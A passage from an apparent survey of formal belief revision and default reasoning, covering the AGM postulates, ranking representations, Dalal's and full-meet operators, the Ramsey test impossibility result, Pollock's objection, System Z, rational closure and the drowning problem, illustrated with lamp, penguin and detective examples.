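We still have to show that the plausibility relation is transitive. Suppose u is at least as plausible as v, and v is at least as plausible as w. Let S be the set of worlds the system still considers possible after learning that one of the three is actual. Superexpansion and Subexpansion, with Extensionality to match equivalent sentences, imply that if the system instead learns that one of a pair of these worlds is actual, and at least one of the pair is in S, it retains exactly the members of the pair that are in S.

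This rule puts u in S. To see why, suppose that u isn't in S.

- If v is in S, then the system would retain only v from the pair u and v, so u would not be at least as plausible as v.
- If v isn't in S either, then S contains only w. The system would retain only w from the pair v and w, so v would not be at least as plausible as w.

Both cases contradict our assumption, so u is in S. By the same rule, the system keeps u from the pair u and w, so u is at least as plausible as w.

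Finally, we need to check that the ranking gives back the revision function we started with. Suppose w is in [K ∗ φ], and let v be any φ-world. The pair w and v overlaps [K ∗ φ], so the last two postulates imply that the system retains w when it learns that one of the pair is actual. So w is at least as plausible as every φ-world. Conversely, suppose w is one of the most plausible φ-worlds. By Consistency, there is some v in [K ∗ φ]. When the system learns that w or v is actual, the same postulates imply that it retains exactly those of the two that are in [K ∗ φ]. It retains w because w is at least as plausible as v, so w is in [K ∗ φ].

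A system that satisfies only the first six postulates can have circular preferences. Suppose it believes that the three lamps, A, B and C, are all off. Let AB be the world in which only A and B are on, and define AC and BC similarly. If the system learns that the actual world is AB or AC, it picks AB. Between AC and BC it picks AC, and between BC and AB it picks BC. Suppose it instead learns only that exactly two lamps are on. If it then considers AB possible, it should also have kept AB when choosing between BC and AB, but it didn't. The same problem arises with AC and BC, so no answer satisfies all eight postulates.

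### Dalal's operator

The theorem guarantees that a ranking exists, but anyone building a system still has to find one. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that AGM theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. Mukesh Dalal's 1988 operator avoids the problem by computing the ranking from the beliefs. The distance between two worlds is the number of basic sentences on which they differ, and a world's level is its distance from the nearest world in [K].

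The system again believes that all three lamps are on and then learns that A and B are not both on. The last column gives the levels for full-meet revision, a cruder method that ranks every world outside [K] equally.

| Lamp A | Lamp B | Lamp C | Fits the news | Dalal's level | Full-meet level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | on | no | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | off | no | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | on | yes | 1 | 1 |
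| off | on | on | yes | 1 | 1 |
| off | off | on | yes | 2 | 1 |
| on | off | off | yes | 2 | 1 |
| off | on | off | yes | 2 | 1 |
| off | off | off | yes | 3 | 1 |

Of the six worlds that fit the news, two are at Dalal's level 1. In both, lamp C is on and exactly one of A and B is on. The system therefore still believes that C is on, and concludes that exactly one of A and B is on but suspends judgment about which. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, notes that Dalal's ranking is faithful to every consistent belief set, as Katsuno and Mendelzon observed, so Dalal's operator satisfies all eight postulates.

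Counting differences treats every basic sentence as equally easy to give up, and the result depends on which sentences we choose as basic. Suppose we replace b with d, "lamps A and B are in the same state". The sentences a, d and c describe the same eight worlds, and all three are true at the start. If A is on and B is off, only d has changed. If both are off, only a has changed. But if A is off and B is on, both a and d have changed, so that world is now at distance 2. On the same news, the system now concludes that B is off and has no view about A. Extensionality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to how the news is worded, not to which basic sentences we use to count differences.

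Listing the worlds is practical for three lamps, but thirty lamps have more than a billion possible worlds. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, so in practice large applications have to approximate it.

### Full-meet revision and unrelated beliefs

The full-meet ranking in the table has only two levels. When the news is consistent with K, this makes no difference, because every AGM revision function then gives K + φ. When the news contradicts K, all the φ-worlds are tied, and the system believes only φ and its consequences. When it is told that lamps A and B are not both on, it stops believing that lamp C is on. If it had also believed that Paris is the capital of France, it would have lost that belief too. Aravanis mentions that Hans Rott called this kind of revision "amnesic".

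Full-meet revision still satisfies all eight postulates because its ranking is faithful, which is surprising if one thinks of AGM as a theory of minimal change. The postulates require old beliefs to be kept only when the new information is consistent with K, or when further information is consistent with an already revised belief set. When new information contradicts K, they don't require any particular old belief to be kept, even if it concerns an unrelated subject.

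Rohit Parikh proposed an extra condition in 1999 to close this gap. Suppose K consists of the consequences of two sentences that share no basic sentences, and the news is about only the basic sentences in the first. Parikh's condition requires the system to revise the first part and leave the second unchanged. The belief set about the lamps divides into a ∧ b and c, and the news concerns only a and b, so the system must still believe c.

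Full-meet revision violates the condition, but Dalal's operator satisfies it because, when K divides in this way, a world's distance from K is the sum of its distances from the two parts. News about the first part doesn't restrict the second, so the nearest worlds where the news is true still agree with K on the second part.

Parikh's condition has a drawback, though, because a belief set doesn't record which beliefs depend on which. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When they learn that the party will not support the subsidy,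 Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

The belief set divides into a sentence about the party and a sentence about Smith, so Parikh's condition requires Bob to go on expecting Smith's vote. But it is sensible for Bob to stop expecting it. AGM allows both Bob's reaction and Abe's, since Bob can consider the world where neither the party nor Smith supports the subsidy more plausible than the world where only Smith does, and Abe can consider it less plausible. A condition strong enough to rule out amnesia for every belief set also rules out Bob's reaction. It seems better to apply Parikh's condition only to systems whose beliefs on different subjects are independent than to treat it as a general requirement of rationality.

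### Where the theorem needs repair

With infinitely many basic sentences, a faithful ranking may violate a postulate because there may be no most plausible worlds that fit the new information. Falakh and colleagues give an example, adapted here to an endless row of lamps. The system believes only that the first lamp is on, and the worlds where it is on are the most plausible. Among the other worlds, those with finitely many lamps on are more plausible the more lamps are on, and those with infinitely many on are the least plausible. The system then learns that the first lamp is off. Every world that fits this news is less plausible than another that also fits it, since a world with finitely many lamps on is always less plausible than one with one more on. There are therefore no most plausible worlds to choose, and the system ends up with an inconsistent belief set, which violates Consistency.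 Grove excluded such cases by requiring every consistent sentence to have most plausible worlds, which is known as the limit assumption.

The construction in the harder half of the proof also fails when there are infinitely many basic sentences. Each sentence contains only finitely many of them, so no sentence is true in exactly two worlds.

A restricted language can cause problems even with only eight worlds. Horn logic allows facts, rules such as "if A and B are on, C is on", and prohibitions such as "A and B are not both on", but it cannot express "A or B is on". If a Horn sentence is true in two worlds, it is also true in the world where the only lamps on are those that are on in both.

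Delgrande and colleagues use this fact to construct a revision function that satisfies all eight postulates but doesn't come from any ranking. In the lamp example, the system initially believes that all three lamps are off. If it is told that A is on, it concludes that B is on and C is off. If it is told that C is on, it concludes that A is on and B is off. If it is told that B is on, it concludes that C is on and A is off. It therefore prefers AB to AC, AC to BC, and BC to AB.

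In full propositional logic, we exposed this circle by telling the system that exactly two lamps are on. No Horn sentence can expose it, because any Horn sentence true in AB, AC and BC is also true in the world where all the lamps are off. The system therefore keeps believing that they are all off, and its choices never violate the last two postulates.

Delgrande and colleagues add a ninth postulate, (Acyc), which excludes such circles. In the lamp example, it applies to a system that considers B possibly on after learning that A is on, A possibly on after learning that C is on, and C possibly on after learning that B is on. The postulate requires such a system to also consider A possibly on after learning that B is on, which the system in the example does not do.

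They also restrict the rankings, because a weak language may have no set of sentences that describes the most plausible worlds exactly. For instance, if the most plausible worlds are one where only A is on and one where only B is on, every Horn sentence true in both is also true when all the lamps are off. The resulting belief set can't exclude that third world, although the ranking does. Their condition, regularity, is that the language can describe exactly whichever worlds the ranking selects. With both additions, they recover the theorem for any language that has finitely many worlds and, for any two of them, a sentence true in the first and false in the second.

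The ranking recovered from a system's revisions may not be unique. Delgrande and colleagues give two rankings that lead to the same revisions in Horn logic. The rankings differ only in how they order two worlds, and no Horn sentence is true in exactly those two. In full propositional logic with finitely many basic sentences, the ranking is unique, because the system's response to "one of these two worlds is actual" shows how it ranks any two worlds.

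Falakh and colleagues keep the original postulates and give up transitivity instead. They count w as at least as plausible as v unless some information compatible with both would lead the system to keep v and exclude w. Two worlds that no information separates are tied, except that worlds in [K] come first. The resulting relation can contain cycles, so it isn't always a ranking. But every consistent piece of information must have at least one most plausible world, and any world that fits the information and is at least as plausible as one of these must also be among them. This version of the theorem covers every logic in which truth at worlds determines what follows from what, including first-order logic and logics with infinite languages. It doesn't cover formalisms such as default logic, whose consequence relation is nonmonotonic.

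They also prove that the circles do not arise in any logic that can express the disjunction of any two sentences. If a system can revise by "φ or ψ" whenever it can revise by φ and ψ separately, and its revisions satisfy the postulates, then some ranking reproduces those revisions.

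## How does belief revision translate into default inference, and where do the two differ?

A ranking of worlds produces an AGM revision function and a default inference relation by the same step: take the most plausible worlds in which φ is true, and see what holds in all of them. Makinson and Gärdenfors (1991), in *Relations between the logic of theory change and nonmonotonic logic*, gave a translation between the two that works on the postulates and rules directly. Hold the belief set K fixed, and define

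φ |~ ψ if and only if ψ ∈ K ∗ φ.

In the penguin example, revising K by "penguin" gives a belief set that contains "bird" and "does not fly", so penguin |~ bird and penguin |~ does not fly. We can also recover K from the relation |~ by using a tautology ⊤, which carries no information. If K is consistent, Inclusion and Vacuity imply that K ∗ ⊤ equals K, so K is the set of sentences the system concludes from ⊤.

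### Postulates and rules

Freund and Lehmann (2002) translate the postulates one by one in *Belief revision and rational inference*. The table follows their matching and adds the rules for Inclusion and Vacuity. "If ... then" is truth-functional here.

| AGM postulate | Rule of inference | What the rule requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | Right Weakening and And | The system concludes whatever follows from its conclusions taken together. |
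| Success | Reflexivity | From φ, it concludes φ. |
| Inclusion | Conditionalization, from ⊤ only | If it concludes χ from φ, it concludes "if φ then χ" from ⊤. |
| Vacuity | Rational Monotonicity, from ⊤ only | If it concludes χ but not ¬φ from ⊤, it concludes χ from φ. |
| Consistency | Consistency preservation | It concludes a contradiction only from a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | Left Logical Equivalence | It draws the same conclusions from equivalent sentences. |
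| Superexpansion | Conditionalization | If it concludes χ from "φ and ψ", it concludes "if ψ then χ" from φ. |
| Subexpansion | Rational Monotonicity | If it concludes χ but not ¬ψ from φ, it concludes χ from "φ and ψ". |

The rules for Inclusion and Vacuity are special cases of the last two, and Freund and Lehmann's proof that the relation is rational uses neither postulate. The two postulates tie the relation to K by ensuring that the system's conclusions from ⊤ are exactly K.

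The table omits Or, Cut and Cautious Monotonicity because they follow from the rest. For Or, suppose φ |~ χ and ψ |~ χ. Since φ is equivalent to "(φ or ψ) and φ", Conditionalization gives (φ or ψ) |~ "if φ then χ", and likewise (φ or ψ) |~ "if ψ then χ". Together with "φ or ψ", these imply χ. For Cut, Conditionalization turns (φ and ψ) |~ χ into φ |~ "if ψ then χ", which together with φ |~ ψ gives φ |~ χ. Cautious Monotonicity follows from Rational Monotonicity because a system that concludes ψ from φ doesn't also conclude ¬ψ unless φ is a contradiction, in which case "φ and ψ" is equivalent to φ. So someone who drops Subexpansion, perhaps because of Stalnaker's composers, also loses Cautious Monotonicity and has to add it back as a separate postulate.

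Freund and Lehmann credit Makinson and Gärdenfors with showing that, for a fixed, consistent belief set K, the AGM revisions of K correspond one to one to the rational, consistency-preserving inference relations whose conclusions from the tautology ⊤ are exactly K. Freund and Lehmann also prove that every rational, consistency-preserving relation comes from some belief set and some AGM revision function.

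Consistency preservation excludes rankings with missing worlds, such as those that make "penguins are birds" a hard constraint. We can easily include these rankings by counting the constraint as part of the logic, so that "a penguin and not a bird" is itself a contradiction.

Makinson and Gärdenfors also found that, under this translation, full-meet revision is very nearly the same as a method of default reasoning that David Poole published in 1988. Poole's method takes a list of defaults, finds every largest part of the list that is consistent with the information, and concludes what follows from each of those parts. The two methods differ in what the list contains. Suppose Poole's list contains only "A is on", "B is on" and "C is on", and the system learns that A and B are not both on. The largest consistent parts are A with C and B with C, so the system still concludes that C is on. Full-meet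 revision starts from a belief set, which is closed under consequence and so also contains "C is on if and only if A and B both are". A largest consistent part can keep that sentence and give up "C is on", so full-meet revision loses the belief that C is on, even though the new information was only about A and B.

### Expectations in place of beliefs

"Set of beliefs" is an awkward name for K when the subject is inference. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the garden infers that it flies, but may never have formed the belief that it isn't a penguin. *Nonmonotonic Inference Based on Expectations* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1994) keeps the mathematics but reinterprets K as a set of expectations. These serve as unstated premises, which the reasoner drops when they conflict with a stated one. An expectation is weaker than an ordinary belief because a person can reason from it without being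 prepared to assert it.

*Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Expectations Orderings, and Conceptual Spaces* (Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, 2022) summarizes the account as classical consequence plus an ordering of sentences by expectation. From φ, the reasoner concludes whatever follows from φ together with every sentence they expect more strongly than ¬φ. A ranking function supplies such an ordering if we measure how strongly the system expects a sentence by the rank of its negation, which is how surprising it would be to find the sentence false.

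In the penguin ranking, "Tweety is not a penguin" and "if Tweety is a bird, it flies" both have strength 1. "If Tweety is a penguin, it is a bird" and "if Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly" both have strength 2. When the system learns that Tweety is a penguin, it keeps only expectations stronger than 1. The two of strength 2 remain, and together with "Tweety is a penguin" they imply that Tweety is a bird and does not fly, which matches the result from the ranking of worlds.

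The new interpretation doesn't change which conclusions the system draws. With no information about Tweety, it should still answer that Tweety isn't a penguin, but that answer may now be only a guess the system is ready to reason from.

Gärdenfors and Makinson had earlier used a similar ordering for revision, called epistemic entrenchment, in which a system gives up less entrenched beliefs first. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) objects that the ordering must compare every sentence with every other, while most domains that AI systems formalize are too incomplete and ambiguous to supply one. He proposes using several partial and sometimes conflicting preferences, and proves that no method of combining them meets all the conditions one would want. His objection is serious for someone who has to write the ordering down, but it matters less for describing a system that already gives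 answers, since nobody has to supply an ordering in advance.

### One background or many

Revision takes a belief set and new information and returns a new belief set. An inference relation takes only the new information, as a premise. A system that just draws inferences keeps the same background beliefs after concluding that a penguin doesn't fly, and can then reason from a different premise.

Makinson and Gärdenfors called the logic of revision potentially more general, since the belief set K can vary as well. They said "potentially" because hardly anyone had explored varying K, and no AGM postulate relates revisions of different belief sets, so each K has its own inference relation.

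Freund and Lehmann add a ninth postulate to connect these relations: if K and K′ both contain ¬φ, then K ∗ φ = K′ ∗ φ. A single relation then determines how to revise every belief set. If φ is consistent with K, the system adds it to K. If φ contradicts K, the system discards K and believes φ and its default consequences. Freund and Lehmann prove that the revision functions satisfying all nine postulates correspond one to one with the rational, consistency-preserving relations, and that the ninth postulate doesn't restrict how a system may revise any single K.

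In their example, a person believes that it will rain in Paris and in Orléans, and then learns that there are no clouds over Paris. If it normally doesn't rain in Orléans when the sky over Paris is clear, the person gives up the belief about Orléans as well. They defend this by arguing that defaults are more stable than beliefs, much as a physicist's methods outlast a particular theory. But under the postulate, the person must discard that belief even after a phone call with someone standing in the rain in Orléans, because what they learned from the call is part of K and the default is not. The ninth postulate makes revision equivalent to inference by letting defaults override what a system has learned, and for most purposes the equivalence doesn't justify losing that information.

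### The Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

A statement φ |~ ψ is about the system and isn't one of the sentences the system believes. We might naturally want the system to believe such conditionals itself. In a 1929 passage quoted in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023), Frank Ramsey suggested that people who argue about "If p, will q?" are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". Under the Ramsey test, the AGM version of this idea, a system accepts "if φ, then ψ", written φ > ψ, exactly when ψ ∈ K ∗ φ.

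The Ramsey test doesn't conflict with the AGM postulates as long as φ > ψ is only another way of writing φ |~ ψ. But Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that it does conflict with them once φ > ψ is itself a sentence in the belief set K.

The conflict arises because the Ramsey test makes revision monotonic in K. Suppose K′ contains everything in K, and ψ ∈ K ∗ φ. By the test, the conditional φ > ψ is in K, so it is also in K′, and therefore ψ ∈ K′ ∗ φ. If one system held all of another's beliefs, it would still hold all of them after both revised by φ.

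To see why this is impossible, suppose a detective knows only that exactly one of Ann, Bob and Carl committed a theft. The detective might learn one of three things next.

- "It was Ann or Bob." If the detective then learned that it wasn't Ann, they would conclude that it was Bob. So they accept "if it wasn't Ann, it was Bob".
- "It was Ann or Carl." For the same reason, they accept "if it wasn't Ann, it was Carl".
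- "It was Ann."

Each piece of news is consistent with what the detective already believes, so by Inclusion and Vacuity they add it and draw the logical consequences. "It was Ann" implies both "it was Ann or Bob" and "it was Ann or Carl", so the third belief set contains everything in the other two, including both conditionals. If the detective with the third belief set then learns that it wasn't Ann, they must conclude that it was Bob and that it was Carl. Only one person did it, so the new belief set is inconsistent. This violates Consistency, because the news itself was consistent.

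The argument requires only three mutually exclusive sentences that are each consistent with the initial beliefs, and almost any useful language has them. Freund and Lehmann give a shorter argument from the same monotonicity. The inconsistent belief set contains every other belief set, so its revision by ⊤ would have to contain every consistent sentence, some of which contradict each other.

The third detective wrongly accepts "if it wasn't Ann, it was Bob" with no evidence against Carl. Under Inclusion, whatever a system believes after a consistent addition must follow logically from its old beliefs and the addition. When this is applied to conditionals, "if it wasn't Ann, it was Bob" becomes a logical consequence of "it was Ann or Bob", so anything that implies "it was Ann or Bob" also implies the conditional.

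Describing the same detectives by rankings avoids the problem. The first detective's ranking has Ann's and Bob's worlds tied at the bottom and Carl's above them. The third's can have Ann's world at the bottom and the other two tied above it, which leaves open who did it if Ann didn't. The third detective holds all of the first's ordinary beliefs, but neither ranking contains the other, so the third need not accept the first's conditional that if Ann didn't do it, Bob did.

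This supports the usual reply to the theorem, that a conditional describes a policy for changing beliefs and isn't one of the beliefs the postulates govern. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* takes this view and attaches conditionals to the system's whole epistemic state, which includes more than a belief set. The reply seems right, but people constantly give each other conditional information, so we still need an account of how to revise by a conditional. *Revision by Conditionals* (2020) remarks that there is surprisingly little research on this, and proposes starting from revision by the corresponding truth-functional sentence and modifying the result as little as possible.

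*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) also distinguishes between a rule given to a system and a conditional that merely passes the Ramsey test. The rule is a lasting constraint that interacts with other rules to shape the ordering, while the conditional reflects whatever ordering results. The paper criticizes both Gärdenfors's and Spohn's theories for losing this distinction.

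### Pollock's objection

Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, reject the whole approach because it leaves out reasons. In their theory, beliefs rest on arguments that begin in perception, and most steps in these arguments are defeasible. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny a step's conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that red lights are shining on it undercuts this reason but is no evidence that the wall isn't red, since red walls also look red in red light.

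They conclude that nearly all the AGM postulates are false. Vacuity fails because an observer who learns that the lighting is red should stop believing that the wall is red, even though the two are consistent. Success fails because someone who sees pink elephants but knows it is a hallucination should not believe that there are any. They also deny that K ∗ φ is well defined, because φ must be learned on some grounds, and different grounds lead to different beliefs. For example, someone who learns that a wall is red by looking at it also learns that the room isn't dark, which they wouldn't learn from the painter's invoice.

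Pollock and Gillies would replace belief sets with inference graphs, which record each conclusion, what supports it and what defeats it. Pollock implemented the theory in an AI system called OSCAR. The graphs keep defeated conclusions because these can still block other conclusions. If Smith and Jones, whom we trust equally, each call the other a liar, we should suspend judgment about both. If Smith then says that it is raining, we shouldn't believe him, even though we haven't concluded that he is a liar.

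A belief set can't represent all this, but a ranking can reproduce more of it than the objection suggests. Among the worlds where the wall looks red, we can put those with normal lighting and a red wall at rank 0, and those with red lighting at rank 1, whether the wall is red or white. The system then concludes from the wall's appearance that it is red, and suspends judgment about its color on learning that the lighting is red. This doesn't violate Vacuity, because the system had also concluded that the lighting was normal. For Smith and Jones, we can give the same rank to the worlds where only Smith lies and those where only Jones does, and leave the weather open wherever Smith lies.

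The dispute is then about whether the system presumes that the lighting is normal. Pollock's reasoner can go from "looks red" to "is red" without concluding anything about the lighting. A system that works like that violates Rational Monotonicity, so no ranking of these worlds fits its conclusions. An observer can test for this by telling the system only that the wall looks red and asking about the lighting.

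Pollock and Gillies also distinguish the beliefs that a reasoner's arguments support so far from those that all possible further reasoning would support. Only the second set is certain to be closed under logical consequence. A program that has to answer in limited time gives conclusions of the first kind, so if its answer fits no ranking, it may simply not have finished reasoning. Two systems can also draw the same conclusions from the same information for different reasons. This doesn't affect the claim that a ranking reproduces their conclusions, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how they reach them.

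### What AGM leaves unspecified

Friedman and Halpern complain in *Belief Revision* that researchers propose postulates and defend them in a few lines of English without saying what the system's state consists of or what status its information has.

Like Abe and Bob, two systems with the same belief set can be in different states and so rightly react differently to the same news. For example, one may be surer that lamp A is on and the other surer about lamp B. We can represent this difference by giving each system its own revision function ∗, but then we have no reason to keep the same ∗ after the next piece of news, because the news may have changed how sure the system is of each belief.

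Friedman and Halpern show that learning something a system already believes can change what it concludes from later news. Suppose the system ranks the possible states of two lamps, A and B, with lower ranks more plausible: both on is rank 0, only B on is rank 1, only A on is rank 2, and neither on is rank 3. If it learns that A and B are not both on, it concludes that only B is on. Now suppose a reliable sensor first confirms that A is on. The system's belief set doesn't change, because it already believed both lamps were on, but the two worlds where A is off become impossible. If it then learns that A and B are not both on, it concludes that only A is on.

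They repair the postulates by restating them for epistemic states. If E is an epistemic state, such as a ranking, and Bel(E) is the belief set it determines, then Success becomes φ ∈ Bel(E ∗ φ). The representation theorem was already a reason to do this, since it assigns each belief set a ranking that the belief set alone doesn't determine.

Changing the notation does less to settle whether a system must believe new information. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a much lighter novel and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her theory after one trial, so whether Success (the requirement that a system believe what it has just learned) holds depends on what we count as learning. If the system treats observations as knowledge, Success holds, but the system can never learn φ and later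 learn ¬φ. If it weighs observations against its existing beliefs, Success can fail.

Default inference avoids part of this problem because φ is a premise, and Reflexivity only requires the system to conclude what it takes as given. For unreliable sources, Friedman and Halpern suggest treating the sensor's reading as the observation and inferring the state of the world from it. "If the sensor reads φ, then φ" becomes a default that other information can override. The pink elephants example needs the same treatment, with "it looks as if there are pink elephants" as the premise. Anyone who tests an AI system by sending it messages must also choose whether the premise is the message's content or the fact that someone sent it. A system that doubts the message violates Reflexivity in the first case but violates no rule in the second.

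## Which ranking does a list of stated defaults determine?

People who want a system to reason by default are more likely to write a few rules than to rank every possible world. The rules constrain the ranking but rarely determine it. A ranking satisfies "if φ, normally ψ" when some world in which φ and ψ are both true is below every world in which φ is true and ψ is false. For example, the list "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" requires the sparrow world to be below the ostrich and ordinary penguin worlds, and the ordinary penguin world to be below the three other penguin worlds. It requires nothing else, so the bat and stone worlds can go anywhere. Of the 545,835 possible rankings of the eight worlds, 13,899 satisfy the list.

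These rankings lead to different conclusions. A system that learns Tweety is a flightless bird concludes that Tweety isn't a penguin if the ostrich is below the ordinary penguin, and that Tweety is a penguin if the order is reversed. Some of the rankings put the stone below everything else, so the system believes from the start that Tweety isn't a bird. Numbering the levels widens the choice further, and *Towards Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation using Conditional Logic Semantics* (2020) points out that infinitely many ranking functions accept a given list.

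A conclusion holds in every ranking that fits the list only if it follows from the list by the six rules. To draw more conclusions, we need a principle for choosing one ranking.

### Tolerance and System Z

Judea Pearl's System Z (1990) determines a ranking by sorting the defaults into levels. A world confirms the default "if φ, normally ψ" if φ and ψ are both true in it, and violates the default if φ is true and ψ is false. If φ is false, the world does neither. A list tolerates a default if some world confirms that default and violates no default on the list.

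1. Find every default that the whole list tolerates. These defaults form level 0.
2. Set them aside, and find every remaining default that the remaining list tolerates. These form level 1.
3. Continue in the same way until no defaults are left. If some are left but the remaining list tolerates none of them, stop, because no ranking satisfies the original list.
4. Give rank 0 to each world that violates no default. For any other world, find the highest level at which it violates a default, and add 1 to get its rank.

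In the penguin example, the list tolerates "birds fly", because the sparrow world confirms it and violates nothing. The list doesn't tolerate the other two defaults. A penguin that is a bird violates "penguins do not fly" if it flies and "birds fly" if it doesn't, so "penguins are birds" is not tolerated. A penguin that doesn't fly violates "birds fly" if it is a bird and "penguins are birds" if it isn't, so "penguins do not fly" is not tolerated either. Only "birds fly" is therefore at level 0. Once we set it aside, the ordinary penguin world confirms both remaining defaults and violates neither, so both are at level 1.

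The sparrow, the bat and the stone violate no rules and get rank 0. The ostrich and the ordinary penguin violate only "birds fly" and get rank 1. Each of the other three penguin worlds violates at least one penguin rule and gets rank 2. This is the penguin ranking from the opening section. Komo and Beierle derive it from a list with a fourth rule, that penguins which are also birds do not fly, but this rule doesn't change any rank.

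The resulting ranking always satisfies the list. If a default is at level j, some world confirms it and violates nothing at level j or higher, so that world has rank at most j. Any world that violates the default has rank at least j + 1.

Suppose we add "birds are normally penguins" to the three rules. Now a flying bird violates "penguins do not fly" if it is a penguin, and the new rule if it isn't, so the list no longer tolerates "birds fly". It doesn't tolerate the other three rules either, so the procedure stops at once with all four left over. No ranking can satisfy such a list. Suppose one did, and take the lowest world that confirms any of the leftover defaults. The leftover list doesn't tolerate that default, so the world violates another one. But the ranking satisfies this other default, so a lower world must confirm it, which contradicts the choice of the lowest world.

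This argument assumes that the "if" part of each default is true in at least one world in the ranking. *Towards Propositional KLM-Style Defeasible Standpoint Logics* (Leisegang, Meyer and Rudolph, 2024) also allows impossible worlds and treats leftover defaults as hard constraints. Adding "birds are normally penguins" would then make birds and penguins impossible. For someone writing rules for a system, it is more useful to treat the leftover defaults as an error report, since they include every rule involved in the conflict.

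### As plausible as the list allows

System Z gives every world the lowest rank it has in any ranking function that satisfies the list. In the penguin example, the sparrow's rank is at least 0, so the ostrich and the ordinary penguin must have ranks of at least 1, and the other penguin worlds must have ranks of at least 2. System Z assigns exactly these ranks.

The same reasoning works for any list. A world that violates a default has a rank of at least 1, because some world that confirms the default must rank lower. If the default is at level 1, every world that confirms it violates some other default on the list, since otherwise it would have been at level 0. Every confirming world therefore has a rank of at least 1, and the violating world has a rank of at least 2. Repeating the argument level by level shows that no ranking function that satisfies the list gives any world a lower rank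 than System Z does.

Lehmann and Magidor arrived at the same inference relation by another route and called it rational closure. They imagine two people who accept the same list of defaults but defend different rational relations. One objects that the other's relation contains a conclusion missing from their own. The other can answer by pointing to a conclusion that only the objector's relation contains, if it concerns a situation that is more usual by the objector's own standards than the one in the objection. The rational closure is the relation whose defender can answer every objection and can raise at least one objection to each rival that the rival's defender can't answer. Every finite list has a rational closure, but some infinite lists do not.

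Leisegang and colleagues describe the principle as an assumption that everything is as normal as possible, which we give up only when there is evidence against it. A detail that no rule mentions therefore makes no difference to a world's rank, so the system concludes that green birds fly and black penguins don't. When rules conflict, the system may reach no conclusion. Given "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists", it concludes nothing about whether a Republican Quaker is a pacifist. But it concludes that a Republican worker is not a pacifist, since neither rule mentions workers.

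The principle is reasonable when whoever wrote the list tried to include every important exception. It is riskier when the list is only a sample of the rules someone accepts, because a missing exception may only mean that nobody wrote it down.

### The drowning problem

Adding "birds have wings" to the original three rules puts it at level 0 with "birds fly" and leaves the penguin rules at level 1. Bourne and Parsons, in *Connecting Lexicographic with Maximum Entropy Entailment*, work through all sixteen worlds and find that System Z does not conclude that penguins have wings. We would expect it to, since penguins are unusual birds only in not flying. A world where the penguin is a flightless bird with wings violates only "birds fly", while the same world without the wings also violates "birds have wings". Both worlds have rank 1, because System Z ranks a world only by the highest level at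 which it violates a default.

The problem is easier to see when rational closure is computed without listing worlds. The procedure treats each default as an ordinary "if ... then" sentence and discards whole levels, starting from level 0, until the remaining sentences are consistent with the given information. Its conclusions are whatever follows from that information and the remaining sentences. "Tweety is a penguin" is inconsistent with the full list, so the procedure discards level 0. This removes "birds fly", which caused the conflict, but also "birds have wings", which didn't. Researchers call this loss of unrelated defaults the drowning problem.

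Lehmann and Magidor defend this result with an example about Swedes. Suppose most Swedes are blond and tall, and we are about to meet Jon, who is Swedish but short. Rational closure doesn't conclude that Jon is blond. If we later learn that most short Swedes are blond, or that most are dark, we can add that as a default. But if the system had concluded that Jon is blond, and we then learned that only half of short Swedes are, we couldn't remove the conclusion by adding a default, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false.

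This argument is about what the list can express. A list could also include a denial, such as "it is not the case that short Swedes are normally blond", to cancel the conclusion. According to *A reconstruction of the multipreference closure* (2019), Richard Booth and Jeff Paris extended rational closure to such lists.

Lehmann later distinguished two readings of a default, which helps to explain why intuitions differ. On the prototypical reading, "birds have wings" describes a typical bird. A penguin isn't a typical bird, so the rule gives no reason to expect it to have wings. On the presumptive reading, which goes back to Reiter, we presume each bird has wings unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Lehmann held that rational closure is correct for the prototypical reading. Someone who writes "birds have wings" as an instruction to a system probably has the presumptive reading in mind.

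### Counting violations and adding penalties

Lehmann's lexicographic closure is a method for the presumptive reading. It keeps System Z's levels but counts how many defaults each world violates at each level. To compare two worlds, we start with the highest level. The world with fewer violations there is more plausible, and if the counts are equal, we move down a level.

Gabriele Kern-Isberner's c-representations give each default a penalty instead, and a world's rank is the sum of the penalties for the defaults it violates. The penalties must be large enough for the resulting ranking to satisfy the list. In symbols, the penalty η on a default must satisfy

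η > (lowest sum of other penalties in a world that confirms it) − (lowest sum of other penalties in a world that violates it).

For a bird rule both sums are 0, so any positive penalty works. Suppose each bird rule has penalty 1. For "penguins are birds", the first sum is 1, because a penguin that is a bird violates "birds fly" unless it violates the higher-penalty rule "penguins do not fly". The second sum is 0, because a flightless penguin that isn't a bird violates no other default. The penalty must therefore be greater than 1, and the smallest whole number that works is 2. The same calculation gives 2 for "penguins do not fly".

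The table compares the methods on the penguin worlds. The violation counts start with level 1, which takes priority.

| Bird | Flies | Wings | Defaults violated | System Z rank | Violations at level 1, level 0 | Sum of penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | birds fly | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | birds fly; birds have wings | 1 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | penguins do not fly | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 |
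| no | no | either | penguins are birds | 2 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| yes | yes | no | penguins do not fly; birds have wings | 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |
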